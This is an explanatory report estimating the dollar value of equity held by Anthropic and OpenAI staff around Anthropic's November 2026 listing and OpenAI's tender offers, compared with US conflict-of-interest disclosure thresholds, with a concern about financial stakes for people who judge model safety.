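# The dollar size of frontier AI lab staff stakes compared with conflict-of-interest thresholds

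## Staff equity and conflict-of-interest rules in outline

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI pay their staff partly in cash and partly in equity, whose value depends on the company's share price. Fore's *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's employees held stakes averaging about $44 million each at the listing price when the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies of General Applicability*, a US health researcher on a federal grant must report an interest in a listed company once it exceeds $5,000. The average Anthropic employee's stake is about 8,800 times that threshold.

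The $44 million is an average over options and promises of shares, most of which staff could not turn into cash on the day of the listing. At $5,000, a researcher has to fill in a form, but crossing that threshold does not by itself bar them from anything.

### How a lab pays in equity

A person's equity stake is everything they hold whose value depends on the company's share price: shares they own, stock options and restricted stock units. Anthropic's staff hold large numbers of both options and restricted stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), which cites the company's final prospectus.

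A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price. Employers usually set it at the share's market value on the day of the grant. A private company's shares don't trade on a public market, so the company often uses the price from its latest funding round, according to CNN Money. The option is worth the share price minus the exercise price. In an example from Fortune (2025), an employee pays $1,000 to exercise 100 options at $10 each and receives shares worth $2,000, for a gain of $1,000. If the share price is below the exercise price, the holder has no reason to exercise the option.

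A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share once they have met certain conditions, usually a length of service. The employee pays nothing for the share, as NerdWallet's *RSUs Vs. Stock Options* explains, so an RSU is worth the full price of a share, while an option is worth only the rise in price since the grant.

Vesting is the process by which an award becomes the employee's own. On the typical schedule in *Restricted stock units (RSU)*, a guide from the share-management software firm Carta, nothing vests until the one-year mark, when a quarter of the grant vests. The rest vests monthly or quarterly over the next three years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. The US tax term for this condition is a "substantial risk of forfeiture", which the IRS's *Equity (Stock)* (2024), a guide for tax auditors, ties to the future performance of substantial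 services. Private companies commonly attach a further condition to RSUs, a stock market listing or a sale of the company, so an employee can serve the full four years and still own no shares.

Take an invented engineer, Ruth, who joins a private lab that has one billion shares. The lab grants her 10,000 options with an exercise price of $10, and 10,000 RSUs, all vesting over four years. The value of the whole grant depends on the share price like this:

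| Share price | 10,000 options | 10,000 RSUs | Whole grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $50 | $400,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| $100 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,900,000 |

Suppose two years have passed and the share price is $50. Ruth has served long enough for half of her grant, and that half is worth $450,000. If her RSUs also require a listing to vest and the lab is still private, only $200,000 of options has vested. Counting the unvested half of the grant as well gives $900,000, and multiplying 20,000 by $50 without subtracting the exercise price gives $1 million. A newspaper could report any of these figures as what Ruth "has".

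### Private valuations and market prices

All of this takes the share price as given, which is likely to overstate the value of staff shares before the company goes public. A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by the number of shares. For a private company, the price comes from the most recent funding round, and investors in that round often buy shares with better terms than those the staff hold.

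*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2018) uses the payments company Square as an example. After its Series E funding round, Square had 253 million common shares and options and 135 million preferred shares. Multiplying all 388 million by the Series E price of $15.46 gave a valuation of $6 billion. But this calculation treated every share as if it had the protections of a Series E share, which common shares lacked. In the published version (2020), Gornall and Strebulaev priced each class of share separately at 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. That average comes from companies of an earlier period, so it doesn't justify cutting an AI lab's valuation by a fixed percentage, but it does give a reason to suspect that stakes calculated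 from a funding round are too high.

When a company is growing, an old valuation tends to make estimates of staff stakes too low. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and that figure still appears beside Anthropic's (2026) announcement that its listing had closed. The listing price six months later implied a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Fore. Part of the increase was new money from the investors who bought in, but an estimate of staff stakes based on the May round would still have been badly out of date by November.

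Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that the shares Anthropic sold had no public market before the offering. Anthropic set the price at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026). A holding of 10,000 shares was therefore worth $830,000 at the offering price and $971,700 at the first day's close. The gain of $141,700 is about 28 times the $5,000 conflict-of-interest threshold for health researchers.

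Staff also cannot immediately convert the full market value of their stock into cash. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and Fore reports that another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company publishes its 2026 earnings.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition comes from a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies. Its second chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement or actions concerning a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve, such as sound research or patients' welfare. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition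 and favours to friends.

Because the definition refers to a "risk", a conflict exists whether or not anyone's judgement has been affected, and identifying one is an assessment of the situation, not the person. If someone's judgement has been affected, the report would classify that as something else, such as scientific misconduct or malpractice, which would call for quite different procedures.

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to circumstances that an outsider can verify. People who learn that they have a conflict often take offence and reply that money would never sway them, or that others should judge the work on its merits. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and that trying seriously would require a slow, intrusive inquiry. It added that most people affected by a decision cannot check its merits, and that the experts who could may not manage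 to do so until the damage is done. Public confidence is a further reason for the rules, since it can suffer even when a decision was right.

The rules concentrate on money because it is the easiest circumstance to verify. The committee considered financial gain easier to count than ambition or friendship, but not necessarily more corrupting. The committee found it "reasonable to assume" that a larger gain is more likely to influence someone, but gave no formula for how much more influence $1 million has than $100,000. It added that one should generally measure the gain against the typical income of the profession, and that even small gifts may sway people without their noticing.

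A comparison in dollars covers only one of the six considerations that the National Academies list for judging how severe a conflict of interest is, the value of the secondary interest. That value bears on how likely undue influence is, as do the length and closeness of the relationship and how much discretion the person has. The other three considerations bear on how bad the result could be. They are the importance of the primary interest, the reach of the consequences, and whether anyone independent reviews the decisions.

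### What the rules require, and when

A conflict-of-interest rule specifies a condition and the consequence of meeting it. The $5,000 figure comes from the regulation covering research that the US Public Health Service funds. That regulation contains all four of the usual consequences.

The lightest consequence is disclosure, in which the researcher tells their institution about the interest. Next comes institutional review, in which an official at the institution decides whether the interest is related to the funded research and, if so, whether it could "directly and significantly" affect how the researcher designs, conducts or reports the work. If both answers are yes, the Code of Federal Regulations classes the interest as a financial conflict of interest. Otherwise it is only a "significant financial interest", the regulation's term for one large enough to disclose. The institution must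 write a plan for managing any conflict. The plan may require recusal, which means taking no part in some or all of the research, or divestment, which means selling some or all of the shares. It may instead require only a milder measure, such as an independent monitor or a statement in the published paper. For a health researcher, then, the institution decides whether to require recusal or divestment. In other fields the law allows less discretion, and a federal official with a disqualifying interest must stay out of the matter even without such a plan.

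The rules use three kinds of trigger, and the same regulation has examples of all three if its earlier version is included. For publicly traded companies, the trigger is $5,000 in equity plus any payments from the company over the past year. For companies whose shares do not trade publicly, any equity interest is a trigger, even a single option. The third kind is a percentage of the company. Under the older rule described in the Federal Register (2011), a researcher could leave out an equity interest only if it was worth no more than $10,000 and made up no more than 5% of the company.

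The choice of trigger matters a great deal when companies are very large. Ruth's 20,000 options and RSUs are worth $1.9 million at $100 a share, but they come to 0.002% of her lab's billion shares, which no plausible percentage test would catch. Five per cent of Anthropic at its listing valuation would be $75 billion. Each of its seven founders holds about $19.9 billion, according to the figures in Fore, so a 5% test alone would miss even them.

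Listing a company also changes which disclosure trigger applies. Until November 2026, a university researcher with Public Health Service funding had to disclose even one Anthropic share if it bore on their university work. At the listing price, the same researcher could hold 60 shares without disclosing them, provided they received no other payments from the company, because the holding would pass $5,000 only with the 61st share.

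### Why compare the two

Comparing staff stakes with these thresholds matters because people at frontier AI companies judge how dangerous their own products are. They test new models for hazardous abilities, interpret the results, and advise on or decide whether a model is safe to release and with what safeguards. In the Institute of Medicine's terms, their primary interest is judging the danger accurately, and their secondary interest is a stake that may lose value if they find the model dangerous. They have wide discretion because the methods are new, and the consequences of their judgements may reach far beyond the company.

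Anthropic treats financial independence as a qualification for one group of overseers. Its registration statement describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, as a group of "financially disinterested trustees". This shows that concern about financial interests exists within the industry, though it doesn't commit Anthropic to the view that its researchers should be disinterested too.

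Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's reading of a document meant to sell shares, and it is not evidence of how equity affects any employee's judgement. But conflict-of-interest rules exist to prevent this sort of suspicion, and a public that cannot check the tests for itself has little else to rely on.

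Lawmakers and agencies wrote most of these rules with researchers on public grants, government officials and advisers to investors in mind, rather than AI lab staff. The health research rule applies only to institutions that take Public Health Service money, and it has an own-employer exclusion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a significant financial interest does not include an investigator's ownership interest in their own institution if that institution is a for-profit company. An Anthropic employee could therefore lead a federally funded health study at Anthropic and hold $44 million of its shares without having to disclose them, while a university colleague on the same study with $5,001 of the same shares would have to disclose them. The exclusion makes some sense because disclosure under the rule goes first to the employer, which already knows that its staff own its stock.

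## What Anthropic's prospectus implies for each employee

Anthropic's final prospectus for its November 2026 listing shows options over 1,774,342,693 shares and RSUs for another 1,026,660,010. EconoTimes multiplied both by the offer price of $83 and got about $232.5 billion. Anthropic had approximately 5,300 employees on 30 September, so the average is $43.9 million per employee, or about 528,000 options and RSUs. The prospectus has no breakdown by employee, so any more detailed figure needs further assumptions.

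Valuing each option at the full $83 ignores the exercise price, which averages $2.91. Exercising every option would cost about $5.2 billion, and subtracting that lowers the average stake per employee by only about $1 million.

| | Shares | Value at $83 | Less exercise cost | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 1,774,342,693 | $147.3 billion | $142.1 billion | $26.8 million |
| RSUs | 1,026,660,010 | $85.2 billion | $85.2 billion | $16.1 million |
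| Both | 2,801,002,703 | $232.5 billion | $227.3 billion | $42.9 million |

The exercise price is only 3.5% of $83, which suggests that most of the options went to people who joined when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its listing value. Someone hired in 2026 is more likely to hold mainly RSUs.

None of the RSUs in the table had met its service condition by 19 November, the first day of trading, so an employee who resigned that day would have lost all of them. The amount staff had already earned therefore excludes the $16.1 million. It is probably also less than the remaining $26.8 million, because a company's outstanding options normally include some that have not vested.

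### Errors in both directions

Some of the options and RSUs belong to Anthropic's seven founders, who are far wealthier than other staff. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, counts 2,185,400 exercisable options and 639,500 RSUs for each founder, or about 20 million in total, which is 0.7% of the pool. The count leaves out awards that vest later. During 2026 Anthropic gave Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, about 1.4 million more options and 2.9 million more RSUs each. If the other five founders received the same, which Gerut thinks likely, the founders' share of the pool rises to about 1.8%. Excluding that share would lower the staff average by about $800,000.

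Former employees could matter more, because the calculation divides everyone's awards by the number of current employees, so any options that former employees kept make the average too high. The RSUs should be largely unaffected, because people normally lose unvested RSUs when they leave. If former employees held a hypothetical quarter of the options, the average after exercise costs would fall from $42.9 million to about $36 million.

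By contrast, counting shares that staff already own would raise the estimate, because the pool contains only options and RSUs. The $232.5 billion excludes shares that someone bought by exercising options in 2024 and kept, as well as RSUs that turned into shares at the listing. Cameron found over 1.1 billion units of equity pay besides the options in an earlier version of the filing, compared with 1.03 billion RSUs in the final prospectus. A likely reason for the drop is that some holders had already served long enough and received their shares when Anthropic listed.

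The rules on selling give a rough idea of how many shares the sum misses. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that non-founder directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. If that represents the 10% of their stock that staff could sell, the group holds 3.15 billion shares, about 350 million more than the entire pool. Those extra shares would be worth $29 billion at $83 a share, or $5.5 million per current employee, although some belong to directors and former employees. If the 10% applies only to vested stock, the sum misses even more shares, because the 3.15 billion would exclude unvested RSUs.

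The average does not account for taxes, so it overstates what an employee would keep after selling. This does not affect the comparison with conflict-of-interest thresholds, which apply to the value of a holding before tax.

The share price matters to both, and it has moved a lot. On 20 November, the second day of trading, the stock closed at $88.30, according to MarketWatch. By 24 November it had closed at $81.91, below the offer price, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports. Applying each price to the same pool, and subtracting the exercise cost, gives these averages per employee:

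| Price | Options | RSUs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | $26.8 million | $16.1 million | $42.9 million |
| $97.17 (close, 19 November) | $31.6 million | $18.8 million | $50.4 million |
| $88.30 (close, 20 November) | $28.6 million | $17.1 million | $45.7 million |
| $81.91 (close, 24 November) | $26.4 million | $15.9 million | $42.3 million |

Each $1 change in the share price changes the average employee's stake by about $530,000. The average employee lost about $8 million on paper between the first close and the close on 24 November. Any estimate of what Anthropic's staff hold therefore needs a date, and the evidence is not precise enough to support figures to the nearest $100,000.

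### The typical employee

The mean doesn't describe the typical employee well because Anthropic didn't share out its equity evenly. The best-known estimate of the distribution comes from Hill, a firm that invests in private companies. Hill estimated that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*. Cameron reports Hill's estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million. About 5,100 employees, or 96% of the workforce, have more than $1 million, according to the version of the figures that the Indian news agency IANS published in *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026).

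Based on these counts, the median stake is just above $10 million. With 5,300 employees, the median is about the 2,650th largest stake, and the 2,800th is worth about $10 million. A smooth curve through Hill's figures gives a median of $11 million or $12 million. The mean is about four times as large, so most employees hold much less than the average reported in headlines.

Cameron describes estimates of this kind as "model-based" and gives no method. Hill's counts are at least compatible with the prospectus, but they allow a wide range for the share held by the 598 at the top. If each of the 598 held exactly $100 million, they would have $59.8 billion together, or 26% of the pool. If everyone else held the smallest amount that Hill's counts allow, the 598 would have about 90%.

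As a middle case, suppose that the 2,202 people with between $10 million and $100 million average $30 million, and that the 2,300 with between $1 million and $10 million average $3 million. The two groups would then hold about $73 billion. That would leave about $159 billion for the 598, or about $267 million each, so 11% of the staff would own more than two-thirds of the pool. Both averages are guesses, and Hill may have counted shares that the pool omits.

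According to CNBC, "at least 400" early hires would be worth $100 million or more, a figure Fore cited on the day of the listing. CNBC's count is separate from Hill's 598 and, because it is a minimum, neither contradicts nor confirms it. The number of employees above $100 million is best given as several hundred.

Estimates by year of hire are harder to reconcile with Hill's. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* cites experts who estimate that the nearly 300 people who joined in 2023 hold at least $100 million each, and that people hired in the past two years hold $10 million to $35 million. But Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS, so at least 4,300 of the 5,300 have joined since. If all of them held $10 million or more, the number of employees above that level would be well over Hill's 2,800.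 The two estimates can't both be right, and the newspaper's ranges are less well supported, since it doesn't name the experts and gives a headcount only for the 2023 hires. Its headline is also slightly overstated, since about 200 employees hold less than $1 million by Hill's figures.

Even Hill's lower numbers imply very large stakes for recent hires. If all of the fewer than 1,000 people employed at the end of 2024 are still at Anthropic and hold more than $10 million each, at least 1,800 of Hill's 2,800 must have joined in 2025 or 2026. The rise in the share price makes this less surprising. In April 2026 the Amodeis sold some shares at $25.91 each, and the offer price seven months later was 3.2 times as high. An RSU award worth $3.1 million at the April price was worth $10 million at the listing.

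Much of that money depends on staying at the company. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has worked at Anthropic for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If nothing vests in the first year, as is usual, about half of its staff had not yet earned any of their initial grant. A typical employee in November 2026 may well have had about $11 million on paper and no shares to sell, but still had a strong financial reason to want the share price to stay up until the award vested.

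The median is a better guide than the mean to the stake of an employee picked at random. The people who decide whether a model is safe to release are more likely to be senior, and early employees have had more time to become senior and to collect cheap options. These decision-makers' stakes may therefore be closer to those of Hill's top group than to the median, though neither Hill's figures nor the prospectus totals identify holders by job.

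### The founders' stakes

The founders' wealth is almost entirely outside the pool of options and RSUs, because they own most of their shares outright. Before the listing, each of the seven held between 231 million and 244 million shares, according to Gerut. At $83 a share, that is $19.2 billion to $20.3 billion each. The near-equality is deliberate. Anthropic pays all seven the same, and in its registration statement it said it considers "internal parity" when setting executives' pay. The Amodeis' salaries rose to $1.4 million a year in July 2026. At the listing, a founder's stake was worth about 14,000 times that salary.

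Gerut's analysis, which predates the offer price, puts each founder's stake at 1.4% to 1.5% of the company. The percentage depends on which shares are counted. MarketWatch reports about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the listing, which would make each founder's stake about 1.7% or 1.8%. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, including those Anthropic would issue for options, RSUs and convertible notes. That lowers each founder's stake to about 1.3%.

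The same choice explains why sources disagree about what Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day. Cameron gives $1.27 trillion, while Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) gives nearly $1.8 trillion. At the closing price of $97.17, 18 billion shares are worth about $1.75 trillion and 13.4 billion are worth $1.30 trillion. Cameron's figure probably leaves out the options, RSUs and notes, but Cameron's article also puts the peak earlier that day at over $2 trillion, which must include them. The stock closed 13% below its opening price, but comparing Cameron's two figures would suggest that Anthropic lost more than a third of its value within hours.

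Fore's article on Anthropic's centimillionaires puts the total wealth of the employees and the seven founders at $433 billion at the first day's closing price, although its headline presents $430 billion as what staff "gained" overnight. The pool of 2.8 billion options and RSUs plus about 1.66 billion founders' shares, at $97.17 each, also comes to $433 billion. Only about $63 billion of that came from the first day's rise from $83 to $97.17. Dividing the full $433 billion by 5,300 would give $82 million per employee, far above the $51 million that the staff pool alone gives at the same price before exercise costs. Most of the difference comes from the seven founders' shares.

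Fore also reports that the total fell to closer to $350 billion after the share price dropped to about $88. The same holdings would be worth about $392 billion at that price, so the two totals probably cover different sets of shares.

Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering at $83 a share, for about $280 million, according to Novaknown. The total for the seven founders is 23,648,646 shares, exactly the number that Anthropic announced existing holders would sell. The founders received nearly $2 billion in total but sold only about 1.4% of their stakes. They can sell some of the remainder about six months after the listing and the rest after about a year, according to 张, in *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权，IPO后持股价值或高达2000亿美元*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

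All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic stock to philanthropy. At the offer price, each would give about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion, and together they would give about $110 billion. Gerut notes that the pledges are not legally binding. She adds that the founders can keep control of Anthropic even after giving the wealth away, so they don't need to delay their giving to keep control.

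Pledged shares count toward a founder's current stake until the founder hands them over. The pledge may still change how much the money matters to the founder. Someone who expects to keep a fifth of a stake gains less personally from a rise in the share price than someone who expects to keep all of it. But a founder who cares about the causes would still have a reason to want the price to rise, because the gift would be larger.

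### When other staff can sell

Companies often make staff wait several months after a listing before they can sell any shares. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their stake on the first day, or about $4.4 million for the average stake at the offer price. That assumes the employee had enough vested stock, which many recent hires probably did not.

As Fore reports the rule, employees could sell 10% of their vested stock on the first day, so someone with $400 million vested could have sold $40 million. The Jerusalem Post's summary line mentions an option to sell "up to $25 million in shares on day one", which reads like a dollar limit. In the article itself, the figure is the top of an estimate that the earliest employees would receive $10 million to $25 million from selling 10% of their holdings. The upper figure corresponds to a $250 million stake.

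The amount that staff sold is unknown. MarketWatch found that 315 million shares were eligible for sale on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, but that figure includes shares held by directors, consultants and former employees. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but the trading volume does not show who sold them.

About 1.3 billion more shares become eligible for sale in four batches between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027. MarketWatch does not identify the holders, but they are probably mainly investors, since Fore puts the next staff sales after the earnings report. Another 1.7 billion shares become eligible on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, and more follow over the rest of the year until the restrictions end.

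If the price stayed at $83, an employee with a fully vested stake of $11 million could sell $1.1 million on the first day and $3.85 million after the earnings report, when a further 35% becomes eligible. They would still hold about $6 million of Anthropic stock.

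## What staff sold in tender offers, 2023 to 2026

Staff at a private lab cannot sell their equity on a stock market, so the company occasionally arranges a tender offer, in which staff may sell a limited number of shares at a set price to investors or the company. Anthropic held tender offers before its listing in November 2026, and OpenAI, which is still private, has held them for years. These sales show how much cash buyers paid, which nobody can work out from a prospectus.

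### How a tender offer works

The company normally negotiates the price with the buyers. In October 2023, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023) reported that OpenAI was discussing a sale at an $86 billion valuation with potential investors, and that the allocation of shares was still undecided. A company can also reuse the price of its latest funding round. OpenAI did this in December 2024, when the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered staff $210 a share, in line with the $157 billion valuation that OpenAI had reached in October (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*).

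Employees must then decide by a deadline how much to sell, if anything. In the SoftBank sale the deadline was 24 December, a week after Goldman's article. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide from a wealth adviser with clients at the company, warns that employees may have only a few weeks to decide.

OpenAI has a two-year rule on who can take part, but reports of it differ. Goldman writes that sellers in 2024 had to have received their units more than two years earlier. For the 2025 sale, Clark (2025) reports in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that sellers needed two years at the company, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) says they needed to have held the shares for two years. A long-serving employee could sell recently granted shares under Clark's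 version, provided they had vested, but not under SiliconANGLE's.

Each person can also sell only up to a limit, which was $10 million in December 2024. If staff offered more than SoftBank wanted to buy, current employees could still sell up to that limit, while former employees were sure of selling only $2 million.

Earlier OpenAI sales had stricter rules for former staff, especially those who had joined competitors. Goldman noted that under the looser rules, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify to sell any OpenAI stock they still owned. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees took part, and there is no evidence that the three held or sold any. But former staff can hold a stake in a rival of their current employer, and an own-employer exclusion would not cover that stake.

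### Why cash is better evidence than a valuation

In a completed tender offer, a buyer has paid for the equity that staff hold. A valuation from a funding round can overstate what staff shares are worth, as Square's did.

A price can also be in doubt until the sale closes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, while the $86 billion sale was in its final stages. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reports that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected either no sale or a lower valuation. For some weeks, staff had no reliable way to value their shares. Altman soon returned, and by late December investors wanted more shares than they could get, according to Fortune (2023). The delayed sale closed in February 2024 at the original valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal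 Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

Even a completed sale sets a price only for the shares that buyers purchase. In December 2024 staff had $2 billion of eligible stock, but SoftBank had agreed to buy at most $1.6 billion, so up to $400 million had no buyer at $210 a share.

The cash from a tender offer also understates the whole stake, often by a lot. Suppose Ruth, the invented engineer with 10,000 options and 10,000 RSUs, has been at her lab for three years when it holds a tender offer at $50 a share. She has vested 7,500 options, and she makes $300,000 after the exercise price by selling all the shares from them. She can't sell any of her RSUs because they require a stock market listing. Her whole grant is worth $900,000 on paper, three times what she received.

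Once Ruth has sold, the $300,000 no longer depends on the share price, and her financial interest in the lab is the part she kept. The amount sold in a tender offer is therefore a minimum for what sellers held just before the sale, but it doesn't show what they hold today.

### OpenAI's sales

By June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, and its employees had received more than $9 billion from them, according to a count by the technology news site The Information cited in *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). The table shows the sales since 2023 with known valuations. A dash means the reports give no figure.

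| Date | Valuation | Total sold | Limit per person | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $27 billion to $29 billion | Possibly $300 million | – | Investors including Thrive Capital |
| February 2024 | $86 billion | – | – | Investors led by Thrive Capital |
| December 2024 | $157 billion | $1.5 billion | $10 million | SoftBank |
| Mid-2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | – | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others |
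| August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | – | OpenAI |

The 2023 total is the least certain. The Information reported a price that implied a valuation of about $27 billion but could not learn the size of the deal. The $300 million figure comes from ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion*, which cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI "raised" that sum from Founders Fund, Thrive Capital and three other firms. SiliconANGLE (2023) had reported in January that Founders Fund and Thrive were negotiating to buy shares from existing holders such as employees, so the two reports probably describe the same deal. But "raised" usually means the company received the money, so some of the $300 million may not have gone to staff. If all of it did, OpenAI's 400 employees at the time received an average of $750,000 each.

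金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, puts the 2024 total at $1.5 billion, slightly less than the maximum SoftBank had agreed to. About 400 current and former employees could take part, when OpenAI employed more than 2,000 people. If all 400 sold, they received an average of $3.75 million each. They held $2 billion of eligible stock between them, so at most half could have had enough to reach the $10 million limit.

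The December 2024 sale and the two sales in 2025 add up to $9.1 billion, nearly all of The Information's total of "more than $9 billion". Unless that total is too low, the other sales included in it must have been small by comparison. The August 2026 buyback brings the sum to more than $16 billion.

OpenAI had previously brought in outside investors to buy employees' shares, but in August 2026 it bought shares from current and former employees itself. 赵 reports in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口* that OpenAI paid from its own balance sheet, five months after a funding round that raised $122 billion. The price is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of the shares' value. An outside investor loses money by paying too much, whereas OpenAI was repeating its March price and had other reasons to pay it, such as keeping staff content before a possible listing.

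Still, the buyback's $852 billion valuation of OpenAI doesn't look generous. Outside investors had paid the same price in March, and the valuation was about 6% below OpenAI's later price on secondary markets, where investors buy existing shares in private companies. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) put that price at $908 billion in July.

### The October 2025 sale

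The best figures on individual sellers are from the October 2025 sale. *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) reported the total of $6.6 billion at the time. A Wall Street Journal report published the amounts per person seven months later. Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* summarise that report.

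More than 600 current and former employees sold, and about 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. Taking 600 as the number of sellers gives this breakdown:

| | Sellers | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold the full $30 million | 75 | $2.25 billion | $30 million |
| Sold less | 525 | $4.35 billion | $8.3 million |
| All sellers | 600 | $6.6 billion | $11 million |

An eighth of the sellers received about a third of the money. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* reports that each employee received close to $11 million, but that is a mean, and most sellers probably received less. The averages are also slightly too high because there were more than 600 sellers. With 650 sellers, the overall average would be $10.2 million, and the 575 below the limit would average $7.6 million.

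People who sold up to the limit often still held shares. Some put these into donor-advised funds, according to Moneywise, which are charitable investment accounts that let a donor claim the tax deduction immediately and choose later where the money goes.

OpenAI had tripled the limit from $10 million to $30 million. Moneywise attributes the change to frustration among top researchers and engineers who could have sold more under a higher limit, while The Decoder attributes it to a request from investors. Both may be right, since a higher limit lets staff sell more and investors buy more. The change added at least $1.5 billion to the sale, because 75 people sold the new maximum, each $20 million more than the old limit allowed.

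As a group, though, staff sold much less than they could have. OpenAI had made $10.3 billion of stock available, according to SiliconANGLE, and holders sold about 64% of it. Ghaffary's anonymous source suggested that this could reflect confidence in the company's long-term prospects. People who keep their stock have a reason to prefer that explanation, and they could also have kept it to defer taxes. Either way, staff kept about $3.7 billion of equity they could have sold, plus any stock that was above the sale limit or that they hadn't held long enough to sell.

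The two-year rule excluded everyone who had joined OpenAI since October 2023, a period of rapid hiring, and the figures leave out eligible staff who sold nothing. Multiplying $11 million by the company's headcount would therefore give a meaningless total.

### Profit participation units

The sellers in October 2025 probably had no ordinary shares to sell. OpenAI had been paying staff in profit participation units (PPUs) instead of the options and RSUs that other technology companies grant. The Information described PPUs in 2023 as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. Outside investors had a similar arrangement. Sherwood News explains that they put money into a for-profit subsidiary and were entitled to a share of its profits, but did not own equity in OpenAI in the usual sense.

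OpenAI was not yet profitable in October 2025, so the buyers of its profit participation units (PPUs) were paying for a share of profits the company had not yet made. But each tender offer set a cash price for the units, which rose with the company's valuation, so a stake in PPUs can be measured much like a stake in shares. Reporters usually called PPUs shares or stock, and Goldman calls them restricted stock units.

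In May 2025, *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means*, by Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, described OpenAI's plan to exchange the units for more conventional stock. OpenAI announced its new structure on 28 October, less than four weeks after the staff sale reportedly closed. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all equity holders have owned the same type of traditional stock. If later investors also received that stock, the price they paid should be a better guide to the value of staff shares than it would be at a company where investors have special protections.

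At the changeover, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft held about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion, the same valuation as in the staff sale. The 47% was therefore worth about $235 billion. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that current and former employees held, but the $6.6 billion that staff had just sold equaled less than 3% of it.

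### Anthropic's sales

Wilson lists two staff sales at Anthropic. The company held its first buyback in May 2025, after investors had valued it at $58 billion, and arranged another sale in early 2026, after a funding round valued it at $350 billion. Smalera (2026) reports in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* that the second sale was completed in April. The reports don't give a total or a limit per person for either sale.

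The Information estimated that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had together received $14 billion from private share sales by June 2026, which sets a rough ceiling on what staff received. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion. If the two estimates cover the same sales, less than $5 billion went to Anthropic's staff and any early investors who sold.

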